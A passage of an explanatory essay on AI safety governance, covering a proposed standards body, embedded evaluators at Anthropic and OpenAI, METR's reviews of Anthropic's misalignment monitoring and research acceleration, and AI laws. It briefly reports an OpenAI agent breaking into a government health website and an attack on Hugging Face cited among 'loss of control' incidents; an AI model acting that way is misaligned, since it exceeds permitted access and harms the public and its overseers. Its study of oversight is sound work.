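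Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA could cover them later if their models crossed a capability threshold. SAFA would write the standards that determine which models cross it, so its founders could influence when their competitors face the cost of an evaluation. Some people in the industry worry that open-model developers will have little say. Leaving Meta out also means that companies paying for the checks can face competition from a rival that skips them.

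Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, which doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Three of the companies behind SAFA also founded the Forum, which already has a mandate to support standards. SAFA would add most if it did what the Forum doesn't, such as certifying auditors and withdrawing certification from any that were too lenient.

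Even certification could create a conflict of interest. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, is reportedly a candidate for scientific adviser. METR assesses AI companies, so if she took the role, SAFA would have to keep her out of any decision about whether METR qualifies.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors into their offices. Previously, assessors mostly tested a model from outside, shortly before its release. Assessors inside the company can also see how developers trained the model, how they use it internally and which warnings they received.

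Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access on 15 October. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. Assessors in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

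OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three arrangements, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and news reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Anthropic has promised permanent access | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
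| Access | Much of what the company's own risk teams see | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests of alignment |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

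Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved.

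If an OpenAI engineer informally tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can't publish the claim unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over bad news. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

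OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce will also give its full findings, including those withheld from the public, to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which has authority over the company.

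Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and thought the programme could plausibly satisfy OpenAI's promise under the White House Accord, but not Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI linked the assessments to the Accord, which supports the view that a vague pledge can lead a company to take concrete action. However, Altman made his promise more than two weeks before the Accord.

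Money and ambition can compromise an assessor even when it has good access. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, though METR accepts free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Goodfire produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor. Its work may improve safety, but it provides less of a check on OpenAI.

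Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR can publish what it finds, which bank examiners usually can't do. But it can only recommend changes, whereas the examiners' agency can order a bank to make them.

### What access revealed

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews give some idea of what outsiders learn when they can see private evidence.

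In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Someone who had read only the summary couldn't have spotted this. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report in response, which would be a modest example of outside scrutiny changing what a company does.

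In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough; they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

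The private version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could also have concluded that the risk was low, but given too much credit to the monitoring and too little to the models' limitations. This matters because, of the reasons for the low risk, those limitations are the most likely to disappear as the models improve.

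METR needed much less access for this review than it has now. It read Anthropic's internal report but didn't yet have employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. Because Anthropic had that right, readers still have to rely partly on METR's statement that the company didn't influence METR's conclusions.

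A larger assessment followed on 5 November. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

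Anthropic's public August report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was therefore numerically defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

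Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of how much AI raises their productivity, as METR itself had warned in May. The estimate of 1.9 doesn't depend on the employees' answers.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable safety argument, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. A second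 assessor with the same access could check METR's conclusions without publishing the details.

Transluce's contract with OpenAI would have ruled out much of this, because the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's research were accelerating in the same way, Transluce might see signs of it but be able to tell only the company and its board committee.

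One assessor can also cover several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act without permission. A shared assessor can apply the same standard to each company, which a coalition of rivals would struggle to do by itself.

### From pledges to laws

None of these assessors can fine a company. Laws can, and several now require things that companies first promised voluntarily.

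| Law | Status | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
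| Australian AI Standards | Announced in November 2026 | Manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly | "Significant", with no amount yet |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that explains how to comply with a compulsory law, the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the EU published it in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models are expected to write a safety framework, normally bring in independent evaluators, and report the worst incidents within days.

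Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the signatories. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the law, so Meta has to prove its compliance in another way. By contrast, a company that stays out of the White House Accord has no obligations under it.

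California's SB 53 turns the central promise of the Seoul commitments into a legal duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state's attorney general can sue a developer that doesn't follow its framework. Companies can still weaken their frameworks, as several did before the law, but they must publish any significantly changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days. The law does not require an outside audit.

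The size of the penalty matters as much as the duty. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. Suppose that company could save $40 million by skipping a precaution, and the authorities caught one such breach in four. Only a fine above $160 million would make skipping it unprofitable. California would have to prove more than 160 separate violations to impose such a fine, while the European maximum for that company would be $600 million. SB 53 probably works more through publicity and the trouble of a lawsuit than through the fine.

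On 10 November 2026, Australia announced a new regulator and compulsory standards for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. The announcement followed an accident in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. The government judged that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident adequately. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet set a start date or defined which models the rules will cover. The government also hasn't said whether regulators could use a company's incident report against it. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that companies may share fewer near misses without some protection.

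The United States has no comparable federal law. One proposal is the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has shared its own version with Congress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. SB 53 could lose some of its force if Congress adopted such a bill.

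Governments can also use laws they already have. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI announced its embedded assessors the same week, but it had promised them in September, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit prompted the announcement.

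### Do voluntary promises prepare laws or delay them?

Supporters of voluntary coalitions argue that companies can try out a rule before lawmakers impose it, and the history of safety frameworks supports them. Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in 2023, the Seoul commitments spread the idea in 2024, and SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory in 2026. Large companies had already shown that they could write these documents, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. Dario Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. If so, at least one company used its voluntary work to support a stricter law.

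Critics reply that a promise can make a law seem unnecessary. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this in experiments on environmental policy, published in 2019, in which they described companies' voluntary programmes to American voters, environmental activists and government officials. Even modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want strict regulation, especially when every company in an industry took part. The experiments measured opinions rather than legislative votes, but they suggest that a pledge signed by nearly all the leading companies could weaken demand for a law more than a pledge signed by a few.

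Online privacy may be an example of such a delay. In 1999, the US Federal Trade Commission advised Congress not to legislate yet because the industry was making progress on its own. A year later, the commission's survey found that only about 20% of busy websites followed all four of its basic privacy principles, and it asked for a law. New leadership dropped the request in 2001, and Congress still hadn't passed a general privacy law by 2025. Lobbying and partisan disputes also contributed, but self-regulation helped delay action during the period when a law had the most support.

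The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. When government action depends on voluntary agreement, a company that opposes regulation can delay it by prolonging the discussion. Opponents of new rules, including Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had already helped stall the draft executive order. The Accord followed within days of those reports.

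In the nuclear industry, INPO's voluntary training programme made a binding rule easier to write, but it also let the regulator put off writing one for most of a decade. A law passed at the end of 1982 required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set requirements for training plant workers. The Commission instead endorsed INPO's programme in 1985. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this wasn't enough, because Congress had asked for mandatory requirements. The Commission issued a binding rule in 1993, using the approach to training that the industry had already adopted.

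Congress could keep the benefit and limit the delay by setting a date in advance, such as the end of 2027, when the Accord's four layers of controls would become compulsory. Companies would have time to discover which audits are practical, but they would gain nothing by delaying. However, they might write vaguer standards if they knew courts would eventually enforce them, so Congress would need to let a regulator tighten the wording.
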